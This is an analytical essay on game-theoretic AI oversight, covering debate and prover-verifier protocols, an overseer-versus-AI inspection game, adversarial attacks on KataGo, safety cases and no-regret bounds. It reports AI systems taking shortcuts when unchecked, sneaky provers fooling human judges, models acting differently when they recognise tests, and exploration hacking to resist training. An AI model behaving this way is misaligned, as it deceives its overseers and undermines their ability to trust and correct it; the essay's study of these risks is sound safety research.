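In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, both debaters might tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium.

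Training may also fail to stay near such an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues warn that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a debater that starts lying by chance. If the skill of exposing lies takes up capacity that a model could use for something else, this is the same cycle as in the inspection game. The skill is useless when debaters are honest, so training lets it fade, and lying becomes a way to win again. Even if the skill takes up no capacity, it may fade when there are no lies to practise on.

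Irving and colleagues' own experiment could not test this. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge network that received no other input. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, while the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. But the debaters chose pixels by searching through possible moves against a fixed judge, so they had no learned strategies to forget. The researchers kept the judge fixed because training it alongside the debaters would require the true answers, which debate is meant to work without. Most later experiments train the judge on questions with known answers.

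### When the prover prefers silence

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the two debaters with one prover, which always argues for "yes", whether or not that is correct. A weaker verifier tries to answer correctly. The verifier's rule is complete if some prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

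The equilibria depend on the order in which the players commit to their strategies. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, every equilibrium is complete and sound. If both commit at once, a complete and sound rule is still an equilibrium, but there is also one in which the verifier ignores the prover. If the prover commits first, it may do best by revealing nothing.

A small example shows why. Suppose the answer to half of all questions is "yes", and the prover can send a valid proof only when the answer is "yes". Otherwise it sends an empty message. The prover's loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes".

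| Share of "yes" answers the prover proves | Verifier's probability of "yes" after an empty message | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.19 |
| 90% | 9% | 1.90 |
| 100% | 0% | Infinite |

On any single "yes" question, the prover does better by sending the proof. But each proof also makes the verifier more suspicious of empty messages, which hurts the prover when the answer is "no". A prover that ignores this effect learns to prove every "yes", while one that anticipates it learns to send no proofs. Anil and colleagues prove both results for gradient learning in a version of this game. Their proof that training reaches the honest protocol assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

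The prover must therefore be slow, but it must not anticipate how its answers will change the judge. Ordinary gradient training meets both conditions. A system that could anticipate these changes might learn to give the judge less to check.

In a version of this toy game with small neural networks, the verifier got five updates for each prover update, and training reached the honest protocol. In a second task, the prover told the verifier where to look for a coloured plus sign in an image. The prover got up to 15 updates for each verifier update, the reverse of what the proof assumes, and training still reached a nearly perfect protocol. However, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout, and Anil and colleagues report the best point in the best of four runs. Their result therefore shows that training can reach a good protocol, but not that it stays there.

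### Keeping old lies in the training data

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to GPT-4-family models and school mathematics problems. In each round, they first trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained a larger prover to play two roles. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role.

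Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same training also produced a model that was better at deceiving people.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if the prover can use any rule, a complete and sound protocol corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. They acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that neural networks can find one efficiently. Their training also differs from the theorem, because a leader would anticipate the next prover, whereas their verifier learned from a mixture of provers from previous rounds. This resembles fictitious play, and it partly protects against the forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared, since old lies stay in the verifier's training data after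 the prover stops using them.

Kirchner and colleagues' prover, which was trained to give checkable answers, was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Kim and Lee avoid this loss by training one model to solve problems and then another, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier can check. They reward the translator for keeping the solver's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

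On a mathematics test, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. A prover trained in roughly the older way scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. In the second round of training, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing false proofs, so the verifier had probably become more robust. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

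Two rounds are too few to show whether play settles or cycles. The verifier's training mixture gives each round twice the weight of the one before, so a trick the sneaky translator stopped using ten rounds ago would make up only about 0.05% of the data. Over a long run, the verifier could still lose the ability to detect it.

### How prover-estimator debate works

A dishonest debater can also win without telling any lie that an opponent could find. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that one of these claims is false. But neither can factor the number, so neither can tell which claim it is. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

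*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. A prover makes an argument, and the opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
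3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then be true. If the prover said "too low", it earns the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse, and if it said "about right", nothing. The estimator earns the negative of the prover's payoff.
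5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with that. At the last level, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose the estimator assigns a 90% probability to a claim that requires two subclaims, and then assigns a 60% probability to both being true. A prover that output "too high" for the first estimate earns 0.3 on average from this inconsistency.

If the prover's argument is obfuscated, the estimator can spread its doubt across the subclaims. For example, if one of four subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 75% chance of being true. If the prover then picks one and says its probability is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 once, so its average gain is zero.

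The stability condition is meant to protect an honest prover from the opposite tactic, in which the estimator casts a little doubt on everything. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong, no matter how the errors overlap. If a conclusion needs all three of its subclaims, ρ is 3, because the errors might never overlap. If all three are true and any two would be enough, ρ is 1.5, because each wrong conclusion requires two errors.

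Because the payoffs grow by a factor of ρ at each level, an estimator that gives false probabilities early and accurate ones later loses more when the inconsistency appears than it gained before. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's overall probability of error.

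### What the theorem requires of training

The prover also earns a small starting reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. With d levels of subclaims, this reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where the largest possible payoff at the last level is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the prover's earnings, measured in units of this reward. If nearly all questions have stable arguments that the prover can answer correctly, an honest prover can earn at least 1 − 2ε on average against any estimator. For any prover that answers wrongly with frequency γ, some estimator can limit the prover's earnings to 1 − γ + ε.

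Now suppose the two are at an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader, where neither can gain ε or more by changing strategy. The prover then earns less than 1 − γ + 2ε. It also earns more than 1 − 3ε, because it could have been honest. Together, these bounds imply that γ is less than 5ε, so the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. If ε is 1%, it is right more than 95% of the time.

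The guarantee depends on getting very close to equilibrium. The next table shows how close when ε is 1% and there are five levels of subclaims.

| Argument at each level | ρ | Starting reward | Largest gain either side may have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three subclaims are enough | 1.5 | 0.088 | 0.0009 |
| All three subclaims are needed | 3 | 0.0014 | 0.000014 |

Training would have to detect these small differences amid payoffs that can reach 1 in a single round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d. Arguments with backup evidence need far fewer debates. But the bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, and going from two subclaims to four multiplies it by 128.

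The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, not that training will produce one. Its proof constructs the estimator by gradient descent on errors measured against the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this procedure can't be run in practice. For training, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the estimator stays close to a best response. This fits the theory of learning at different speeds, in which the slower player in a zero-sum game can reach the outcome it would get by moving first, but the theory guarantees only local equilibria.

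### The first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims in place of people. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, as recommended in the theory.

Training had little effect. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the starting model's. With the larger models, the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to each other, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

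Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives did not become equilibria that gradient training could learn, and they call this failure structural rather than a result of scale. But their evidence better fits the simpler explanation that the models barely learned to play. A prover that stays where it started has neither settled at a bad equilibrium nor cycled around a good one. Guan and Hou also write that the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator, but a prover that did so consistently would have earned positive rewards.

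The estimator's failure is even harder to attribute to the game. Its task was close to ordinary prediction, since it was learning to match the judges' verdicts on subclaims from a prover that hardly changed. Guan and Hou trained it on the squared error of its probabilities, not on the theorem's payoffs. The likely causes of its failure are limitations they list, such as small models, noisy verdicts and incoherent subclaims. The prover also had little time to learn, with only 20 updates in 100 iterations.

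Their proposed follow-up would help separate the two explanations. They would first make the verdicts reliable, then train the estimator on a fixed set of subclaims, and only then let both sides learn together. If the estimator learned well on its own but failed once the prover began to adapt, that would be evidence that the game's equilibrium is hard to learn.

Overman and Bayati successfully trained two language models together to ask and oversee. But those models shared a goal and began with frequent oversight, while a prover and an estimator have opposed payoffs.

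### Reaching equilibrium without further training

A model can also adapt during a game without changing its weights, by reasoning about what its opponent has done so far. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies agents that do this in a game repeated indefinitely. Each agent has a list of strategies its opponent might be following. After every round, it updates the probability of each strategy, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and plays a best response to it. Kang proves that play eventually comes as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

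The proof assumes that everyone sees every action. Each agent's list of possible opponent strategies must be finite and include the true one, and the evidence must eventually rule out any strategy that would call for a different response. The proof also requires a condition on the payoffs, which Kang describes as excluding games without an equilibrium in fixed actions, such as rock-paper-scissors.

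The inspection game has no such equilibrium, yet it meets the formal condition. The condition holds if at least one player can commit to a fixed action that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff its opponent could force on it. An overseer who always checks gets −1, and no AI strategy can force the overseer's payoff below that.

Even so, the theorem wouldn't predict 25% checks and 20% shortcuts, because the repeated game has many other equilibria. For example, the overseer could trust the AI on every task while the AI takes a shortcut on every tenth one. If either side departs from this pattern, both switch permanently to the one-shot equilibrium. Both do better under the pattern than at the one-shot equilibrium, so neither gains by departing if both are patient enough. But this works only if the overseer sees what the AI does on unchecked tasks.

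Kang also analyses a simpler method, in which each agent predicts the opponent's next action and chooses the best reply. If all agents do this and their predictions become accurate, play settles at an equilibrium of the one-shot game in which each agent sticks to one action. The inspection game has no such equilibrium, so two agents using this method could never both learn to predict each other accurately.

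Kang tested these methods with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small reasoning model, in five games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each game had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds, and Kang reports that the results confirmed the theory's predictions. But all five games have equilibria in which neither player randomizes. The program also gave the model a short list of possible strategies, none of them random, so one unexpected action was enough to rule a strategy out.

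An overseer in the inspection game would need much more evidence. To distinguish an AI that takes shortcuts on 20% of tasks from one that takes them on 10%, the overseer needs about 50 checks, or 200 tasks if it checks a quarter of them. The AI would also have to keep the same strategy throughout. If its strategy changed whenever the developer retrained the model, the overseer's list of possible strategies would have to include that changing strategy from the start.

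## How can one test whether an equilibrium has been reached?

When a developer trains an AI system against an overseer, the easiest evidence to collect is a curve of rewards or error rates over time. A flat curve may mean that the players have reached an equilibrium, but it can have other causes. The learning signal may be too weak, as it probably was in Guan and Hou's debate training. A player may be stuck at a local optimum, where only a large change would help. Play may also be in a slow stretch of a cycle. In the inspection game's cycle, the AI takes shortcuts on fewer than 5% of tasks for about a third of the time, so someone who stopped watching during that stretch would think it had settled into complying.

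Some curves are flat whatever the players do. A program that plays against a copy of itself wins half its games on average, whether it plays badly or well. A running average also flattens as more results are added.

### The gain from switching

Exploitability, the gain from switching to a best response, is a more direct test. *ApproxED* (2023) looks for equilibria by minimising an approximation of it, in games where earlier methods often cycle. For player i, exploitability is

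eᵢ = max uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σⱼ) − uᵢ(σᵢ, σⱼ),

where uᵢ is the player's expected payoff, σᵢ is its current strategy, σⱼ is the other player's strategy, and the maximum runs over every strategy σ′ᵢ that player i could use instead. Both players' values are zero at a Nash equilibrium and nowhere else.

Suppose the overseer checks 50% of tasks and the AI takes shortcuts on 50%. The overseer's expected payoff is −1 from checking and −5 × 0.5 = −2.5 from trusting, so it averages −1.75 and would gain 0.75 by always checking. The AI's expected payoff is 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1 from taking a shortcut and 0 from complying, so it averages −0.5 and would gain 0.5 by always complying. The two gains total 1.25.

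| Checks | Shortcuts | Where this occurs | Overseer's gain | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | Starting point of the loop | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 2% | Fewest shortcuts on the loop | 0.2 | 0 |
| 25% | 58% | Most shortcuts on the loop | 1.4 | 0 |
| 26% | 0% | Overseer leads | 0.26 | 0 |

The overseer does best in the last of the five rows, losing only 0.26 per task. Exploitability there is above zero because the overseer could save that 0.26 by no longer checking, at least until the AI adapted. By contrast, the Oversight Game's equilibrium without oversight has an exploitability of zero, so low exploitability does not mean that play is safe.

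Many published formulas apply only to zero-sum games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) adds up what each side's best response would earn. It does not need to subtract the current payoffs, because these cancel out in a zero-sum game, but they don't cancel out in the inspection game. There, the best responses earn −1 and 0 both at equilibrium and when each side is at 50%, so the zero-sum formula would give the same answer for both.

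### Training an opponent

In large games nobody can calculate a best response exactly, but a tester can look for a good one by freezing one player and using ordinary reinforcement learning to train the other to beat it. This works because the frozen player is then just part of the environment. The newly trained player's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might gain more.

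A test can miss a weakness if the trained player is too simple. Against the engineer who checks 25% of tasks but never two in a row, an AI that treats every task alike gains nothing, while one that remembers the previous task gains 0.25 per task.

Timbers and colleagues tried their method on poker games in which they knew each player's exact exploitability. Against a player who always calls, their trained opponent found 69% of the exploitability, while an older method that uses poker knowledge found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the trained opponent found 99% and the older method 65%. A tester should therefore try several methods and keep the largest result.

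Ordinary matches can be even less informative. In a small poker game, a strong program beat a trained agent by 0.72 per hand on average. Exact best responses would have beaten that agent by about 2.4 per hand, slightly more than against a player who acted at random.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

The best-known use of this test is on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory and to surround and capture groups of enemy stones. KataGo is far stronger than any human and learned mainly by playing itself. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, so one might expect KataGo to be hard to exploit.

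In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, called adversaries, against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position but could not see its weights. The first adversary led KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, that is, without looking ahead. Training this adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

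The researchers then added a rule that blocked this trick, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. This adversary beat the unpatched KataGo in 97% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a search that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. In games split evenly between black and white, a player at equilibrium would win at least half on average against any opponent, so KataGo fell short by at least 47 percentage points.

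Even amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring of stones, so these estimates didn't reveal the weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. One alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a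 vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness.

| Frozen program | Positions examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
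| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of games used a new trick that involved no ring, and the others used variations on the ring. These variations look alike to a human, who can easily defend against all of them, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to the next.

The nine rounds are the closest parallel to an overseer and an AI system that keep adapting to each other. After each round, the defending program could beat all the earlier adversaries as long as it did some search, so it wasn't losing old defences in the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared in debate. But it hadn't reached an equilibrium. An adversary that had never played against the earlier defenders won 81% of games against the final one after using less than 5% as much computation as that defender.

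The defenders from rounds five, six and eight had seemed robust because the adversaries trained against them won few games, but the last adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in local optima. Anyone who had stopped the experiment at round eight might have concluded that the defender was robust, when the adversary had only failed to find its weaknesses.

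The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games won only 4% when the final defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit. But in December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited these attacks as evidence of imperfections in programs like KataGo.

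Simpler games allow an exact test. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares self-play programs with perfect solvers in Connect Four and Chomp, another small board game. It distinguishes superhuman play, which beats strong opponents, from perfect play, which picks a best move in every position. A program can have a high win rate and still fail to pick a best move in some positions.

The Go results mean that a monitor's record against the AI systems it trained with is weak evidence of how it will perform against a new one. A developer who wants to claim that a monitor is near equilibrium should train new adversaries against it, from several starting points, and repeat this after every fix. If the adversaries fail, the developer should report how much computation they used, because the result shows only that a successful attack requires at least roughly that much computation by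 the methods tried.

The adversary must also be trained to maximise its own payoff rather than minimise its opponent's. In Go these goals are the same, because whatever one side gains the other loses, but in the inspection game they differ. If both sides are at 50%, an AI trained to do the overseer as much harm as possible would take every shortcut. This would lower the overseer's payoff from −1.75 to −3, but it would also lower the AI's own payoff from −0.5 to −1. Such an adversary measures the worst that could happen to the overseer, which is useful to know but isn't exploitability.

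### When the overseer is a person

A tester cannot hold a human overseer's behavior fixed, because a reviewer who faces thousands of attacks will learn from them or get tired, and cannot be reset before the next adversary. A developer could train a model to imitate the reviewer and attack that instead, but an attack that beats the model may not work on the reviewer. Wang and colleagues' adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two superhuman Go programs it had not been trained against. Both programs still had the weakness it exploited, since people later used the same trick to beat them. So if an attack developed on the model fails to fool the reviewer, a slightly different one might still succeed.

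The tester also has to know the overseer's payoffs, and inferring them from the overseer's choices can make the test circular. Suppose an analyst sees the overseer check half the time and the AI take shortcuts half the time, but knows neither side's payoffs. If a missed shortcut loses the overseer 2 instead of 5, checking and trusting are equally good for the overseer. If an exposed shortcut loses the AI 1 instead of 3, the AI's two actions are also equally good. Under these payoffs the behaviour is an exact Nash equilibrium, although it had a total exploitability of 1.25 under the original ones.

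An analyst can partly infer an overseer's payoffs from how often they check at different shortcut rates. Suppose an engineer checks 38% of tasks when the AI takes shortcuts on 10% of them, and 73% when it takes them on 40%. If the log-odds of checking rise linearly with the shortcut rate, as in quantal response equilibrium, the engineer is indifferent at a rate of about 20%. The cost of a check is then a fifth of what a timely check saves. The analyst still can't tell how large either amount is, because a careful engineer with little at stake and a careless one with a lot at stake would behave identically. This method also mistakes consistent errors for preferences, since an engineer who underestimates the harm from shortcuts behaves like one who doesn't mind it. The analyst therefore needs outside evidence, such as the hours that reviews take and the cost of past failures.

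### What a record of choices can show

An analyst can estimate an overseer's regret without assuming an equilibrium. In 2015, Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos took this approach with bidders in online advertising auctions, working out which payoffs were consistent with each level of regret.

Suppose an engineer checks 40 of 100 tasks and finds 12 shortcuts, where each check loses 1 and each caught shortcut saves 5. Compared with trusting everything, the checks lost 40 and saved 60, so the engineer has no regret about having checked. That is true however many shortcuts the engineer missed, but whether the engineer should have checked everything depends on that number. If the engineer chose the 40 tasks at random, the best estimate is that 30% of the other 60 also contained shortcuts, which gives a regret of 0.3 per task, averaged over all 100. But with only 40 checks, the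 true shortcut rate could easily be anywhere from 16% to 44%, and the regret anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7, so the record doesn't show whether the engineer should have checked more.

With more data, low regret on both sides narrows the possible range of average play. In the inspection game, if neither side would have gained more than 0.05 per task from any single fixed action, the share of tasks with undetected shortcuts must have averaged between 7% and 17%, compared with 15% at the Nash equilibrium. But low regret doesn't show whether current play has settled.

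To detect a cycle, an analyst can plot the checking rate against the shortcut rate for each period and see which way the points move around their centre. In the inspection game, the loop always runs in the same direction. If play only fluctuated at random around an equilibrium, each move would be equally likely to go either way. A company that changed its checking policy every quarter would have about 12 moves after three years, and at least 10 would have to go in the predicted direction for the probability of a chance result to be below 5%. A slower cycle might not complete one loop in that time, and the AI system would probably have changed several times.

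### When the AI recognises the test

All these methods assume that the players behave in the test as they would in ordinary use. An AI system that recognises a test is playing a different game, because it can expect someone to examine everything it does. If it complies in the test, the tester learns little about what it would do when the overseer checks only 10% of tasks.

Recent models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. The model did not necessarily behave differently in all of those cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's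 finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for the model. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

The change can be large enough to alter what an overseer should do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model, took a shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the prompt also stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. In the inspection game, an overseer should check an AI that takes the shortcut 34% of the time and trust one that takes it 7% of the time.

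Models do not always behave better in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. If an AI takes shortcuts on 10% of tasks in a test, its rate in real use could therefore be higher or lower, and the tester would need data from real use to know.

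## What is a safety guarantee worth if training does not converge?

Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases, or documents like them, for their most capable future systems. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Some proposed safety cases depend on the claim that training has reached an equilibrium. If a developer can't show this, the argument's value depends on which of its steps still hold.

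### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and sends back a paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The developer trains the agent through prover-estimator debate or a similar game and argues for four claims:

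1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any other policy, however different.
2. At every such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The second claim compares debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument to its end and consults human judges about each one. Debate is meant to give nearly the same answers with far less work. The prover-estimator theorem supports this part of the claim, but it doesn't show that the judges are right. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure.

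They divide the first claim into three parts.

| Part of the first claim | Evidence offered | Gaps they admit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient models that play an approximate global equilibrium exist | A proof that the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover | The protocol was still unpublished |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Further training brings little improvement, and the outputs look reasonable | None |
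| The local equilibrium is an approximate global one | Fast methods exist for games small enough to write out as a table | Debate is not such a game; training may get stuck; nobody can yet guarantee enough exploration |

The second part also has a gap, because a system can stop improving without being at any equilibrium. Suppose the AI in the inspection game takes every shortcut and never tries complying during training. Training can reinforce only what a system does, so the AI never learns that complying is better. The overseer ends up checking every task, and the AI's reward curve is flat at −3 per task, even though it would gain 3 per task by complying. This failure would be visible in the AI's outputs, but a debater that never tried a certain kind of counterargument might look reasonable.

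A model might also deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward, so that training doesn't reinforce them. This is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues think it is the main reason a local equilibrium might fall short of a global one, but they call that view mostly a hunch. They therefore want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. They have several ideas for getting one, such as training one debater further against a frozen copy of the other, but no reliable method.

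Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Exploration Hacking* that the problem can occur. They fine-tuned language models to underperform in specific ways, and these models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, while still doing well on related tasks. The researchers had taught the models to resist, so this shows that resistance can work, but not that it arises by itself. However, current frontier models also reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* includes this kind of strategic withholding in its research agenda.

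The third claim depends on convergence more than Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in their sketch. They rely on continued training to correct any drift after release. This works if the equilibrium is stable, meaning that training shrinks small departures from it. In the inspection game, however, continued training drives both sides around the loop, and the same could happen in debate if its equilibrium requires randomising. The developer therefore needs to show both that training reached the equilibrium and that it would return there after a disturbance.

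### How much a claim requires of training

Other equilibrium-based claims require more or less of training than this one does.

| Where the claim holds | Example | What training must do |
|---|---|---|
| At one equilibrium | In the Oversight Game, some equilibrium avoids every unsafe action | Reach that equilibrium and no other |
| At every equilibrium | When the verifier commits first, its rule is complete and sound | Reach an exact equilibrium |
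| At every approximate equilibrium | In prover-estimator debate, the prover is nearly always right | Get within a stated distance of an equilibrium and stay there |
| For every coarse correlated equilibrium | In the inspection game, undetected shortcuts average 15% | Leave both sides with low regret, even if play keeps moving |
| Along every path | An overseer who checks every task never loses more than 1 per task | Nothing |

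Claims lower in the table generally assume less about training. But they also cover more outcomes, so fewer of them are true.

A claim that holds at an exact equilibrium can fail badly near that equilibrium. Suppose the overseer commits to checking 26% of tasks. The AI's best response is to comply, but taking a shortcut lowers its average payoff by only 0.04. An AI that comes within 0.04 of its best response could therefore take every shortcut, and the overseer would lose 0.26 + 0.74 × 5 = 3.96 per task. If the overseer checked 50% of tasks, an AI with the same margin of error could take shortcuts on at most 4% of them.

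The prover-estimator theorem allows for such errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a developer can judge whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff, because a good estimator can keep that payoff below a known threshold if the prover is often wrong. This helps only if the estimator is good, since a weak one might let a dishonest prover get as high a payoff as an honest one.

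The value of a guarantee also depends on whether it covers the final model or an average of all the versions so far. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) surveys training methods that treat alignment as a game between competing answers. Some of their guarantees cover only the average. The final model has the same guarantee only if the method has last-iterate convergence.

### Bounds that hold for learners who never settle

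Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, explains why some claims about the total cost of a game hold for any players with low regret. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

Suppose ten AI agents each send one request a day to one of ten reviewers. Each agent waits an hour for every request that its reviewer receives that day, including its own. The agents wait 10 hours in total if they all choose different reviewers and 100 hours if they all choose the same one.

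Now imagine a plan that assigns agent 1 to reviewer 1, agent 2 to reviewer 2, and so on. If reviewer 1 currently has x₁ requests, agent 1 would wait at most x₁ + 1 hours by following the plan while everyone else carried on as before. Adding this up for all ten agents gives at most

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) + 10 = 20 hours,

because there are ten requests altogether. At an equilibrium, no agent would gain by following the plan alone, so the agents wait at most 20 hours in total, or twice the minimum.

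The bound of 20 hours holds for any arrangement of the requests, so the agents don't have to be at an equilibrium. If each agent has no regret, its average wait is no longer than if it had always used its planned reviewer. Adding up these averages gives the same bound of 20 hours, even if the agents keep changing reviewers forever.

Roughgarden calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every current outcome s and every plan s*,

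Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

The left side adds up the cost each player would have if that player alone followed the plan. C is the total cost for all players. When μ is below 1, the average total cost of no-regret play is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the lowest possible cost. In the example with reviewers, λ = 2 and μ = 0 are enough for the plan that minimises waiting. For all games in which players share resources and delays rise linearly with use, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 give a bound of 2.5, provided no coefficient is negative. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) adds that if players still have a small regret, the bound worsens by an amount roughly proportional to that regret.

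The argument gives a useful bound only if a player can do reasonably well by following a good plan even when the others don't. Roughgarden's counterexamples include network-building games, where one player's change can cut the network in two. The Oversight Game has a similar problem, since an AI gains nothing by asking if the human trusts it anyway. When harm is certain, losses are 50 per step in the equilibrium without oversight and 0.2 in the one with oversight, so no bound that covers every equilibrium can be better than a factor of 250.

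### Objections to these bounds

Piliouras and colleagues argue that bounds on the cost at equilibrium are a poor guide to how learners behave. In standard examples where that cost reaches 2.5 times the minimum, learning moves away from the equilibrium from almost every starting point, so the bound is much too pessimistic.

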